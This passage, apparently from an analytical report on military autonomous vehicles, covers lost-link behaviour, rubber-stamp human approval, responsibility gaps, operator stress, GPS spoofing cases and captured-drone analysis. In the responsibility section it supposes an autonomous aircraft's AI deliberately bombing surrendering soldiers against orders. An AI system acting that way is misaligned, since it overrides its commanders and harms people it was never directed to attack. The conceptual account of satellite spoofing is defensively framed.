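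In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat rammed it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, identifies the makers as two rivals, Saronic and BlackSea. Video described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) shows the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

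Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that directed them. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The DIU later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but the pause does not prove that its product caused either accident.

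A communication fault can occur between two programs or in the radio link. A fault between programs can leave a boat obeying an old command even when the radio works perfectly, so a stronger radio would not help. A fault in the radio link troubled the commander at Fort Campbell, whose display showed vehicle positions at least half a minute old. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second moves 600 metres in half a minute. Operators can also make mistakes when the link works and the system does what its designers intended. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the officer gave an order without realising what it would set off.

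Each type of fault needs its own remedy. Engineers can find a software fault by testing the boat and its control program together, and can mark old positions on the display so that nobody mistakes them for current ones. A clear warning that "ready" means "fire" would reduce the risk of the officer's mistake more than another hour of general training. The public account of the boat collision leaves out which fault came first, so readers can't tell which remedy would have prevented it.

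The boats also show why a stop command is not always enough. A boat without power drifts, and other vessels have to avoid it, whereas a land vehicle that stops on firm ground normally stays where it is. The officials already knew that the first boat had stalled, but the second one did not stop in time.

### When no command can arrive

If the link fails altogether, the vehicle follows the lost-link behaviour that people had to choose before it left. The main options are to return, wait, continue or self-destruct.

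**Returning** saves the vehicle and ends the attack, but an opponent may follow it back to its crew. To return, the vehicle must also be able to determine its position, and the jammer that cut the link may have blocked satellite navigation too. Friendly forces may fire on a returning aircraft that cannot identify itself, as happened to the Tornado with two people aboard.

**Waiting** gives the operator a chance to reconnect. But a stopped land vehicle may block a road or be captured, and a vessel may drift into a shipping lane. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle until it runs out of fuel or battery power, and will then come down wherever it is. If the jammer stays on, waiting only delays the choice between the other three options.

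**Continuing** the attack after the link is lost defeats the jamming, which is why drones with terminal guidance do it. But nobody can cancel the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the target or a ceasefire begins. This matters less in the last 15 seconds of a dive than in an hour-long flight. Some variants of Russia's V2U have no receiver, so nobody can cancel their attacks at any point after launch.

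**Self-destruction** keeps the vehicle and its software away from the opponent, but the explosion or falling wreckage can kill people below. Self-destruction could also let an opponent destroy an entire fleet by jamming it.

The force also has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres before it reacts if the limit is 10 seconds, and 2.4 kilometres if the limit is two minutes. But with the shorter limit, a hill that briefly blocks the signal could trigger the response by accident. Neither limit would suit a submerged craft, which is out of contact for hours by design.

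An attack drone's response to losing its link can change during the mission. It could return if the link fails before a person has selected a target, but continue if the link fails in the final 300 metres. A person would still decide on each attack beforehand, but couldn't reverse that decision if the link failed in those last metres.

### Approval in name only

Even with a good link, an operator may approve attacks without really judging them. An opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief argues that human approval can become a formality when there are more targets than people can review and the fighting moves faster than they can react. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide how to use scarce ammunition.

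The weekly total alone does not show whether analysts have time to check each detection. At 12 seconds each, 12,000 reviews take 40 hours, one person's normal working week. At two minutes each, they take 400 hours, or ten people's. An army can find ten analysts, but it is harder to find enough during an assault, when hundreds of detections may arrive in an hour. The article does not report how long Ukrainian analysts take or how often they reject a detection, so it shows a risk that they approve detections without really checking them, but not that this has happened. Because ammunition is short, someone must also choose which targets to strike rather than approve them all.

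The claim doesn't fit every Ukrainian weapon either. A pilot who marks a tank for terminal guidance has selected that tank, even if the selection is wrong. Operators don't approve each interception by the Octopus interceptor, so there is no formal approval that could become meaningless.

Patriot provides better evidence that a human check can be a formality, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had only one track to judge, not thousands of targets. US policy already required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience, officials could consider little more than "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet that requirement. He regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

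An army could test its reviewers by inserting known errors among the targets and recording how many they reject. If reviewers reject most of the errors when they have 30 seconds but almost none when they have six, an approval needs more than six seconds. Six-second reviews would raise the limit from four requests to eight, but the extra approvals would be worthless if nobody can spot a mistake that quickly.

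Commanders could also space out the requests. If drones send their review requests at least 12 seconds apart, no queue forms, and every command arrives with 720 metres to spare. Ten drones would then reach their targets over 108 seconds instead of all at once, which gives the opponent more time to shoot them down. A force defending against drones cannot space out its requests this way, because the attacker decides when the drones arrive.

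## Who is responsible for what the machine does, and what does the work do to operators?

An operator who had six seconds to approve an attack still approved it, and investigators will probably start with that person if the attack kills civilians. If the operator's link to the machine failed before approval and the machine attacked anyway, nobody approved the attack on that particular target.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to find and attack military trucks along a road. An operator must approve each attack while the link works, but the officer has set the drone to continue without approval if the link fails. After 12 minutes a jammer cuts the link. Three minutes later the software classifies a civilian truck as military, and the drone hits it and kills two people.

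Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame for these deaths. Criminal responsibility concerns whether a court can convict a particular person, which usually depends on what that person knew and intended. State responsibility concerns whether the country broke international law and owes reparation. A country can be responsible even if none of its soldiers committed a crime.

### The responsibility gap

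The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that sufficiently autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, and war-crimes trials need defendants.
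2. People are responsible only for what they can control.
3. The designers of a machine that learns from experience can neither control nor predict everything it does. If they warned the army about its limits, the army accepted the risk.
4. An officer's orders influence such a machine but do not determine its choices, so it is unfair to blame the officer for them.
5. The machine cannot answer for the deaths either, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
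6. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths, and using the machine is unethical.

The second step is an old principle in ethics and criminal law. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates it with a driver who has her car checked regularly but still loses a wheel and crashes. She caused the crash but is not to blame for it.

Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery, whose commander accepts the risk of stray shells. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise argues that AI intensifies an old problem, since artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced the people who use force from the people it harms.

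The drone in the example is closer to artillery than to Sparrow's aircraft. If engineers train its recognition software beforehand and leave it unchanged in flight, the drone does not learn or form its own aims during the mission. It can still make mistakes that nobody expected, and some philosophers cited by Kneer and Christen trace the responsibility gap to such systems' complexity and opacity rather than to learning.

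But an officer can foresee how often software will be wrong without foreseeing each mistake. If the drone used the illustrative recogniser described earlier and attacked everything it flagged on a road where 2% of objects are military, the officer should expect about seven in ten attacks to hit non-military objects. The officer could therefore have predicted that the drone would hit a civilian vehicle, though not that it would be this truck.

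### Who answers for the truck?

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but are too immature to be held responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson. They hold Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for killings by the children his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. An adult who hands a learner the car keys and leaves is likewise negligent. By this reasoning, the officer is responsible for the truck if the officer knew, or should have known, how often the software made such mistakes.

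Responsibility is harder to assign if the drone had done well in testing. Simpson and Müller address this by borrowing the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system has to meet. An engineer has to build a bridge to the required standard, an official has to inspect it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. The driver is at fault if a seven-ton truck collapses a bridge marked for five tons, but perhaps nobody is at fault if the bridge is destroyed by a flood expected once in 300 years.

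By this reasoning, the drone's developer is to blame if it knew that the software confused civilian trucks with military ones and concealed the defect. Officials are to blame if they accepted too low a standard, and the officer is to blame for using the drone in conditions it was not approved for. If everyone did their job and the error was a rare accident, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame. They think such a weapon can still be permissible if it distributes risk fairly. This leaves a gap in responsibility, but whether the gap should rule out the weapon depends on how often such cases occur.

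A single strike cannot show whether the drone meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients, since only results from many patients can show whether the rate is acceptable. Suppose an army accepts one wrong strike in 100. If errors are independent, a drone that meets this standard has about a 9% chance of making at least two errors in 50 strikes, so two errors could be bad luck. Twenty errors in 500 strikes is the same 4% rate, but a drone that meets the standard has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making at least that many.

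Another option is "blank check" responsibility, proposed by Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for what the drone does. This would give the families in the example someone to hold responsible, and might make a general more careful about approving the drone. It only partly meets Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment, because the general would have volunteered but would still have no control over the flight.

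*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to connect a commander's intent with a weapon that may later be out of contact. For the truck, a directive could specify the stretch of road, the permitted targets and what the drone should do if it lost the link. The officer would then have explicitly decided that the drone should continue, and could not treat this as a technical default.

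Convicting the officer of a war crime would be harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. The officer meant to hit military trucks, and it is far from settled whether ignoring a known error rate amounts to intent. Commanders can also be guilty when they should have known about their forces' crimes and failed to prevent them. But that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which software cannot do.

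The state has less room to avoid responsibility. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and soldiers launched the drone. The state could still argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, which might not break the law. It could also compensate the families without admitting fault, as the United States did for the passengers killed by the Vincennes, but this would not satisfy Sparrow's condition that a person answer for the deaths. No treaty assigns responsibility for autonomous weapons specifically, though states planned to discuss a possible basis for an instrument on them in Geneva in November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*).

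### The records an investigation would need

All of these judgements depend on what people knew and when. For the truck, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Times of link loss and of each command | Whether the operator could have stopped the attack |
| Time of any approval, with the image on the screen | What the operator saw, and for how long |
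| Mission settings and the name of whoever set them | Who allowed the drone to continue alone, where and against what |
| Sensor data and the software's classifications | What the drone detected, and why it attacked |
| Software version | Whether the army had tested the version that flew |
| Test results and defect reports | What the developer and the officer knew beforehand |
| Results of other strikes with the same version | Whether the error was rare or part of a pattern |

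A one-way attack drone usually destroys its records when it explodes. Once the link fails, it cannot send data back either, so the attacks with the least human control leave the least evidence. A protected recorder might survive, but it would add weight and cost to a cheap drone, and an opponent who found it could study the software. Saving the settings, the software version and everything the control station receives is much cheaper. Those records would show who chose to let the drone continue, even if its last camera images were lost.

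### Blaming the nearest person

Without such records, the operator is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019), a study in a dairy factory, found something similar. It used a model of causal responsibility, introduced in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), to estimate how much a control-room worker contributed to the outcome of a common fault. The automation handled the fault so much better than the worker that the worker's best strategy was always to follow it. The study put the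 worker's causal contribution at zero, but managers and other observers tended to assign the worker much more responsibility.

A zero on this measure does not always excuse an operator. Someone who approves every alert unchecked also scores zero, because they add nothing to the software's decisions, and whether they deserve blame depends on whether they had time to check. In the truck case the operator had no link, so taking more care would not have helped. Investigators do not always find fault only with the operator. The British inquiry into the Patriot attack on the Tornado also identified faults in the software, training and equipment.

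Kneer and Christen used Sparrow's case to test how the public assigns responsibility. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the conditions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general separately, from 1 to 7.

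Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average rating overall was still above the midpoint of the scale, although philosophers widely agree that blaming such a system makes no sense. Participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, but still less responsible than the human pilot. The combined ratings for general and pilot did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions.

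The paper later says that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system, but in its own ratings people blamed those commanders more than commanders who sent a human pilot. The story had no remote operator or manufacturer, and the AI acted deliberately. So the experiment supports the view that people move some blame from the machine to the commander, but it did not test whether they would blame an operator who had lost the link.

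### Stress among remote crews

The work can harm operators in ways besides exposing them to blame. Crews of armed remotely piloted aircraft may watch people for long periods, attack them and then see the results on a screen.

The most useful comparison with other pilots comes from US Air Force medical records. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared 709 pilots of remote aircraft with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The remote pilots had 25.0 mental-health diagnoses or counselling episodes per 1,000 person-years, and the others had 15.9. After adjustment for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems, the remote pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), so the study did not establish a difference. Pilots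 in both groups may also have hidden symptoms for fear of losing permission to fly.

Estimates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) vary with the method and the group. Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army drone operators, without a confidence interval. It also describes PTSD rates among drone operators as similar to, and sometimes higher than, those of certain combat troops. The 8.2% figure covers new cases over two years, so it is not comparable to the 4.3% from a single survey. Otto and Webber's adjusted results are another reason for caution.

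Israeli operators reported fewer problems. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave questionnaires to 41 of them, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were below the cut-offs for a diagnosis. But a low average doesn't rule out severe symptoms in a few people, and some operators may have been less candid because the researchers worked for the Israeli military.

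In other surveys by Chappelle's team, US crews attributed their exhaustion mainly to long hours, shift work and too few staff. Software that takes over routine flying could help, unless the force uses the time saved to give each operator more vehicles.

Moral injury is lasting distress after someone takes part in, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. The review reports that it is often significant among drone operators, but gives no rate. *Conscientious Centaurs* suggests that soldiers could also suffer moral injury when a machine they work with breaks the laws of war on its own, because they may feel responsible for what it did. The article calls this a theoretical exploration, and no survey described here tested it.

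These studies covered people who work with remotely piloted aircraft, not people who supervise weapons that select their own targets. The American crews also mostly worked far from the fighting, whereas Ukrainian operators are targets themselves, so the Ukrainians' rates of PTSD could be much higher for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

### Approving an attack and watching one

Supervising an autonomous weapon might feel different from flying a drone because the person does less. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions the sense of agency. They measure it indirectly, using people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this effect in a simulator where participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid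 a conflict. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reports that participants judged the delay to be longer as software took over more of the choice and execution across four levels of automation. This suggests that they felt less in control.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated attack decision. Playing drone operators, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether to attack an enemy near friendly troops. Five allies would die if the enemy was left alone, but an attack might kill allies nearby. With 20 allies nearby and a 20% risk, for example, an attack would kill four on average, so the software would recommend attacking.

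The cadets rated their responsibility from −100 to 100 after each block of trials. The average was 84 when they had only a basic visual aid, 72 when the software also displayed the risk and 59 when it recommended a decision. The amount of help did not significantly change how often they attacked or how long they judged the delay to be, which was the indirect measure of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three levels of help may have been too similar to affect that measure.

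Research suggests that orders can make both the person who gives them and the person who obeys them feel less responsible. In the experiments described in *Only giving orders?*, people who obeyed coercive orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, adds that the people giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. These experiments involved orders between people, but if the same happens with machines, both the officer who launches a drone and the operator who approves its attacks could feel less responsible than someone who flies and fires it alone.

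Feeling less responsible might protect an operator from moral injury, or might make the operator check targets less carefully. Salatino and colleagues did not track the cadets' mental health, and the cadets always made the final choice. An experiment on human-on-the-loop weapons would have to compare people who approve each attack with people who can only stop attacks, using the same targets and time limit. It would also need to count the mistaken attacks each group let through, since people can feel less responsible and still check just as carefully.

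## Can an opponent misdirect, take over or capture a vehicle?

Opponents have repeatedly used false satellite signals to send unmanned aircraft off course. If a vehicle is not where the screen shows it, an operator can check a target carefully and still approve the wrong one. Vehicles are also captured, and Ukrainian specialists take captured Russian drones apart every day. Taking over a military vehicle's controls is harder, and the best-known claim to have done so, Iran's account of how it obtained a US spy drone in 2011, remains unproven.

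Autonomy changes which of these attacks work. An opponent can jam the control link to a remotely driven vehicle or, in principle, send false commands over it. Neither attack works on a vehicle that needs no link, but such a vehicle depends more on its sensors, maps, software and suppliers.

The vehicle may also have nobody watching it. A pilot who sees a river on the video where the map shows a road knows that something is wrong. A supervisor with 100 vehicles mostly sees the positions they report, and a misled vehicle reports a false position that looks normal. If the vehicle has no link, the supervisor doesn't receive even the false position.

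### How a false signal moves a vehicle

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver subtracts that time from the signal's arrival time and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one signal seems to arrive a microsecond late, the calculated distance is about 300 metres too long.

The receiver's own clock is also slightly wrong. If its error is b, the measured distance is

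measured distance = true distance + c × b,

where c is the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. If every signal arrives a microsecond late, the calculation puts the whole delay into b, and the position stays correct. Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the vehicle accepts as real, therefore takes a set of false signals that are consistent with one another and point to the wrong place. Jamming only has to drown the real ones out.

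Real GPS signals are weak because they come from more than 20,000 kilometres away. A signal sent with the same power from 450 kilometres away would arrive about 2,000 times stronger. In The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*, cybersecurity expert Alexander Litreev says a false signal needs to be only slightly "louder" than the real one.

In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, University of Texas researchers used false navigation signals to misdirect a drone. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test at White Sands, New Mexico. The helicopter drone, about 1.5 metres long, hovered 18 metres above the desert while a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent the signals. These made the drone's software calculate that the aircraft was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety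 pilot stood by to prevent a crash.

The drone had an altimeter and did not use the height that its satellite receiver calculated. But its software still used the receiver's figure for vertical speed to estimate height, and this was enough to bring the drone down despite the altimeter.

The test also showed that steering a drone is much harder than disrupting it. The false signals broke the autopilot's normal corrections, so the sender had to make them instead, and needed to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to control it precisely. In 2013 the same laboratory took over the navigation system of a large yacht in the Mediterranean, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Were US sailors 'spoofed' into Iranian waters?*.

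### Stray drones in the Baltic

Some of the long-range drones that Ukraine flies north toward Russian ports and refineries have ended up in NATO countries, and Lithuania blames Russian spoofing. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that one hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026 and exploded. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia.

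A Lithuanian official said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36, and that their range was up to 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how his agency measured the range and that Moscow has often denied such accusations. Ziarul de Gardă's *Un oficial din Lituania avertizează că Rusia poate falsifica semnalele GPS* reports that the agency estimated the range from disturbances in the position signals that aircraft broadcast.

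If so, the figure probably applies to aircraft at high altitude. By the horizon formula given earlier, a transmitter on a 30-metre mast can reach an airliner at about 10,800 metres from 450 kilometres away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 64 kilometres. The Kaliningrad antennas alone therefore can't easily explain a low-flying drone going astray near Estonia, hundreds of kilometres away. Litreev also mentions Pskov and St Petersburg, both much closer to Estonia, as possible transmitter sites. A stray drone's wreckage may not show whether it was misdirected, because jamming or a technical fault could also have sent it off course.

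The interference has continued. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported in November that Russian jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad were affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

### Ships that appeared to be on land

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, instruments on nearby ships falsely showed the ships at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites two counts of the disruption. The shipping-intelligence firm Windward found that jamming and spoofing disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March. The Lloyd's count covers more days but fewer ships, so the two firms probably counted different things.

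These ships had crews and were not the targets. All sides in conflict zones use such interference to send drones and missiles off course, and it affects every receiver in range. Iran is particularly "prolific" at spoofing, according to The Week's *How GPS jamming is playing havoc in the Middle East*.

A crew does not always catch the error. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia's position seemed to jump hundreds of miles south while the ship was crossing the Red Sea. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the crew became disoriented, the ship ran aground, and the salvage took more than five weeks. An unmanned vessel has nobody aboard to look for a lighthouse or notice breaking waves. The incidents that Lloyd's List logged typically lasted three or four hours, long enough for a vessel travelling at 10 knots to cover 56 to 74 kilometres.

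### The RQ-170: captured, but how?

In early December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, and Iran then showed it on television, almost undamaged. The US and Iranian governments agree that Iran got the aircraft but disagree about how.

Iran gave more than one account. Some early reports said its forces had shot the drone down, but within a day the semi-official Fars agency quoted a military official who said an electronic-warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). An unnamed Iranian engineer later gave the version that became famous in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said specialists had jammed the satellite link, which made the drone fly home on autopilot, and had then spoofed its navigation so that it landed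 in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

US officials said that the operators had lost contact with the drone and that Iran had merely picked it up. One told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". But officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain how the aircraft had come down intact. The Washington Free Beacon later quoted an anonymous official who cited US reports, still unpublished, that Iran had spoofed the drone.

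A technical problem with the engineer's story is that the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", but mention a conjecture that could make them plausible. If the drone was designed to switch to civilian signals when it lost the military ones, jamming the military signals and spoofing the civilian ones might have worked. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is not public.

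The Texas test is sometimes cited in support of Iran's claim. It showed that spoofing could move a drone that used civilian signals and was hovering 620 metres from the transmitter, but not that spoofing could land a military jet at a chosen place. In *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the University of Texas at Austin itself said that the RQ-170 case had "underscored — but not proven" the danger. The slight damage to the RQ-170's undercarriage fits a rough landing at a spot the autopilot had mistaken for a runway, but a malfunction could also have caused a rough landing. Without the aircraft's flight data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

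The engineer's account describes a real weakness, whether or not Iran exploited it. If a vehicle is programmed to return home when it loses its link, and it navigates by satellite alone, an opponent can cut the link and then try to use false satellite signals to direct the vehicle somewhere else.

### Taking over the controls

Spoofing makes a vehicle's software miscalculate its position, but to take over the controls, an opponent has to send commands that the vehicle obeys. A well-designed link prevents this by attaching to each command a code that only someone with the secret key can compute. Each command also carries a number that changes every time, so the vehicle rejects a recorded command if an opponent replays it. Encryption that only hides a command's content is not enough. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) argued that engineers needed to secure control links before large numbers of drones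 entered civilian airspace.

The link may also pass through the opponent's equipment. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that early V2Us, which are Russian attack drones, could send video and receive commands over the mobile-phone network using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. A provider that identifies such a card can block it. V2Us still had modems in June and July 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The later variants had no external communications, so an opponent could not interfere with them this way.

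In 2023 Nico Schiller and colleagues, security researchers in Germany, reported 16 vulnerabilities in commercial drones from the Chinese maker DJI, some of which would have let an attacker crash a drone in flight. The researchers had told DJI beforehand so that it could fix the flaws. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used DJI drones, but these laboratory findings do not mean that anyone exploited the flaws in combat.

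### Finding the way without satellites

Each way of navigating without ordinary satellite signals has its own limits.

**Protected satellite signals.** A military receiver with the right key can reject a signal that lacks the correct code. Civilian receivers can check a digital signature instead, which Europe's Galileo satellites now provide. A receiver can confirm a signal's source only when a signature arrives, and the proposals Shepard and colleagues discussed in 2012 left up to five minutes between checks of each satellite. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers six kilometres in that time. Jamming can still block signed and encrypted signals.

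An antenna that senses direction gives a different kind of protection, because real signals come from satellites all over the sky, whereas false ones may all come from one transmitter. Such an antenna adds cost and usually requires extra hardware.

**Inertial navigation.** Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds these up from a known starting point to estimate the vehicle's position. An opponent can't jam or spoof the result by radio, but small measurement errors also add up. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant a, the position error after time t is ½at². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 1.1 metres after 15 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

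Position errors from gyroscopes grow even faster. Gyroscope drift tilts the software's estimate of which way is down, so part of gravity is counted as sideways acceleration. If the gyroscope drifts at a constant rate ω, the position error after time t is about gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drift of 10 degrees per hour causes an error of about 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten, by which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second has covered only 12 kilometres. Better sensors drift far less but cost more. Even the cheap ones in this example are good enough for the last 15 seconds of an attack, if a drone loses its signal close to the target.

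**Matching the ground to a map.** A drone can correct this drift by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored images. The V2U has a 128-gigabyte drive for such images. Uncompressed colour photographs with half-metre pixels take up 12 megabytes per square kilometre, so the drive could hold images of a square roughly 100 kilometres on each side. The drone also has a downward-facing laser that measures its height above the ground, and a series of these measurements can be matched against a map of hills and valleys.

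The stored images have to resemble the camera's view. Calibre Defence notes that this is a limitation where fighting has changed the terrain, and snow, cloud or darkness can cause the same problem. Open water has no fixed features to match.

**The magnetic field.** In autumn 2026 Ukrainian researchers found a magnetometer in a Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) reports that they suspected it could keep the drone on course under jamming but were still investigating its purpose. A magnetometer can serve as a compass, which gives direction but not position. To find its position, the drone would also need a detailed map of local variations in Earth's magnetic field and a way to subtract the magnetism of its own motors and wiring.

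| Method | Over open water | Under water |
|---|---|---|
| Protected satellite signals | Yes | No |
| Inertial sensors | Yes, with growing error | Yes, with growing error |
| Camera and stored images | Only near a coast | Only close to a mapped seabed, in clear water |
| Height profile of the terrain | No for aircraft; vessels can use sonar | Yes, with sonar and a seabed map |
| Magnetic field | Yes, given a good map | Yes, given a good map |
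| Signals from communications satellites | Yes | No |
| Sonar speed measurement | Where the seabed is in range | Where the seabed is in range |

Satellite signals don't reach a craft deep under water, so nobody can spoof them there. When it surfaces to correct its position, however, a spoofed signal could give it a false correction, which it would carry through the whole of the next dive. Its position error grows during a dive even without an attack. If its speed measurement is off by 0.1 metres per second, its estimated position drifts by 360 metres every hour. Land vehicles can check their position most easily, because they can count wheel turns, compare landmarks and stop while the software or a person works out where they are, although the wheel count is less accurate when wheels slip in mud.

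**Cross-checking.** If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, software can reject the one that differs from the other two, provided those two do not share a weakness. The Texas drone had several sensors but no rule for rejecting the false speed. The check must also allow for ordinary drift, and a false position that shifts slowly enough may stay within that limit. A more accurate inertial sensor drifts less, so the limit can be tighter and spoofing is easier to detect.

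Detection helps only if the vehicle has something else to navigate by. Shepard and colleagues recommended pairing it with a navigation mode that works without satellites. For an armed vehicle, designers also have to decide how uncertain its position may become before it must abandon an attack. Otherwise, a drone that homes in on an object by camera might mistake a similar object in the wrong town for its target.

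### What a captured vehicle reveals

Radio Svoboda's *Технології війни під мікроскопом* describes a workshop of the Ukrainian Navy's 310th electronic-warfare regiment that examines drones units in the south have shot down or forced to land. One soldier reads off the radio frequencies a drone uses and passes them to jamming units. Another studies the software for weaknesses that could keep others of the same model from flying. Encrypted data takes longer to access. The team spent the most time on the Orlan, a Russian reconnaissance drone, and found that one of its circuit boards could work in either the aircraft or the ground station, depending on the settings.

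An opponent can learn more from a captured drone's software and stored data than from its hardware. Software on recovered V2Us indicated that Russia was developing courier versions. According to CSIS, the drones reportedly run YOLOv5, an object-recognition network that anyone can download, and the developers had trained it for this use. A drone's stored maps can show where it was going, and its logs may show where it took off. Damage does not always destroy such data. Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov used 43 storage devices to develop a method for recovering data from failed drone storage.

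An opponent who copies a drone's recognition model can test which objects it recognises, which is a first step toward fooling it. Developers can encrypt the model, but a drone that works without a link has to carry the key. They can put the key in a chip that erases itself when someone opens it, or load the model only into memory that empties when the power fails. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have had neither protection, since investigators found its software unencrypted. Erasing everything would also destroy the evidence that investigators need after a mistaken attack. Giving each vehicle its own key has fewer drawbacks, and it prevents a captured drone from exposing other drones' data.

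Knowledge from captured drones goes out of date. The Ukrainian researchers who found the magnetometer estimate that a countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify a drone again after two or three months. The drone may therefore change as many as three times before the countermeasure is ready.

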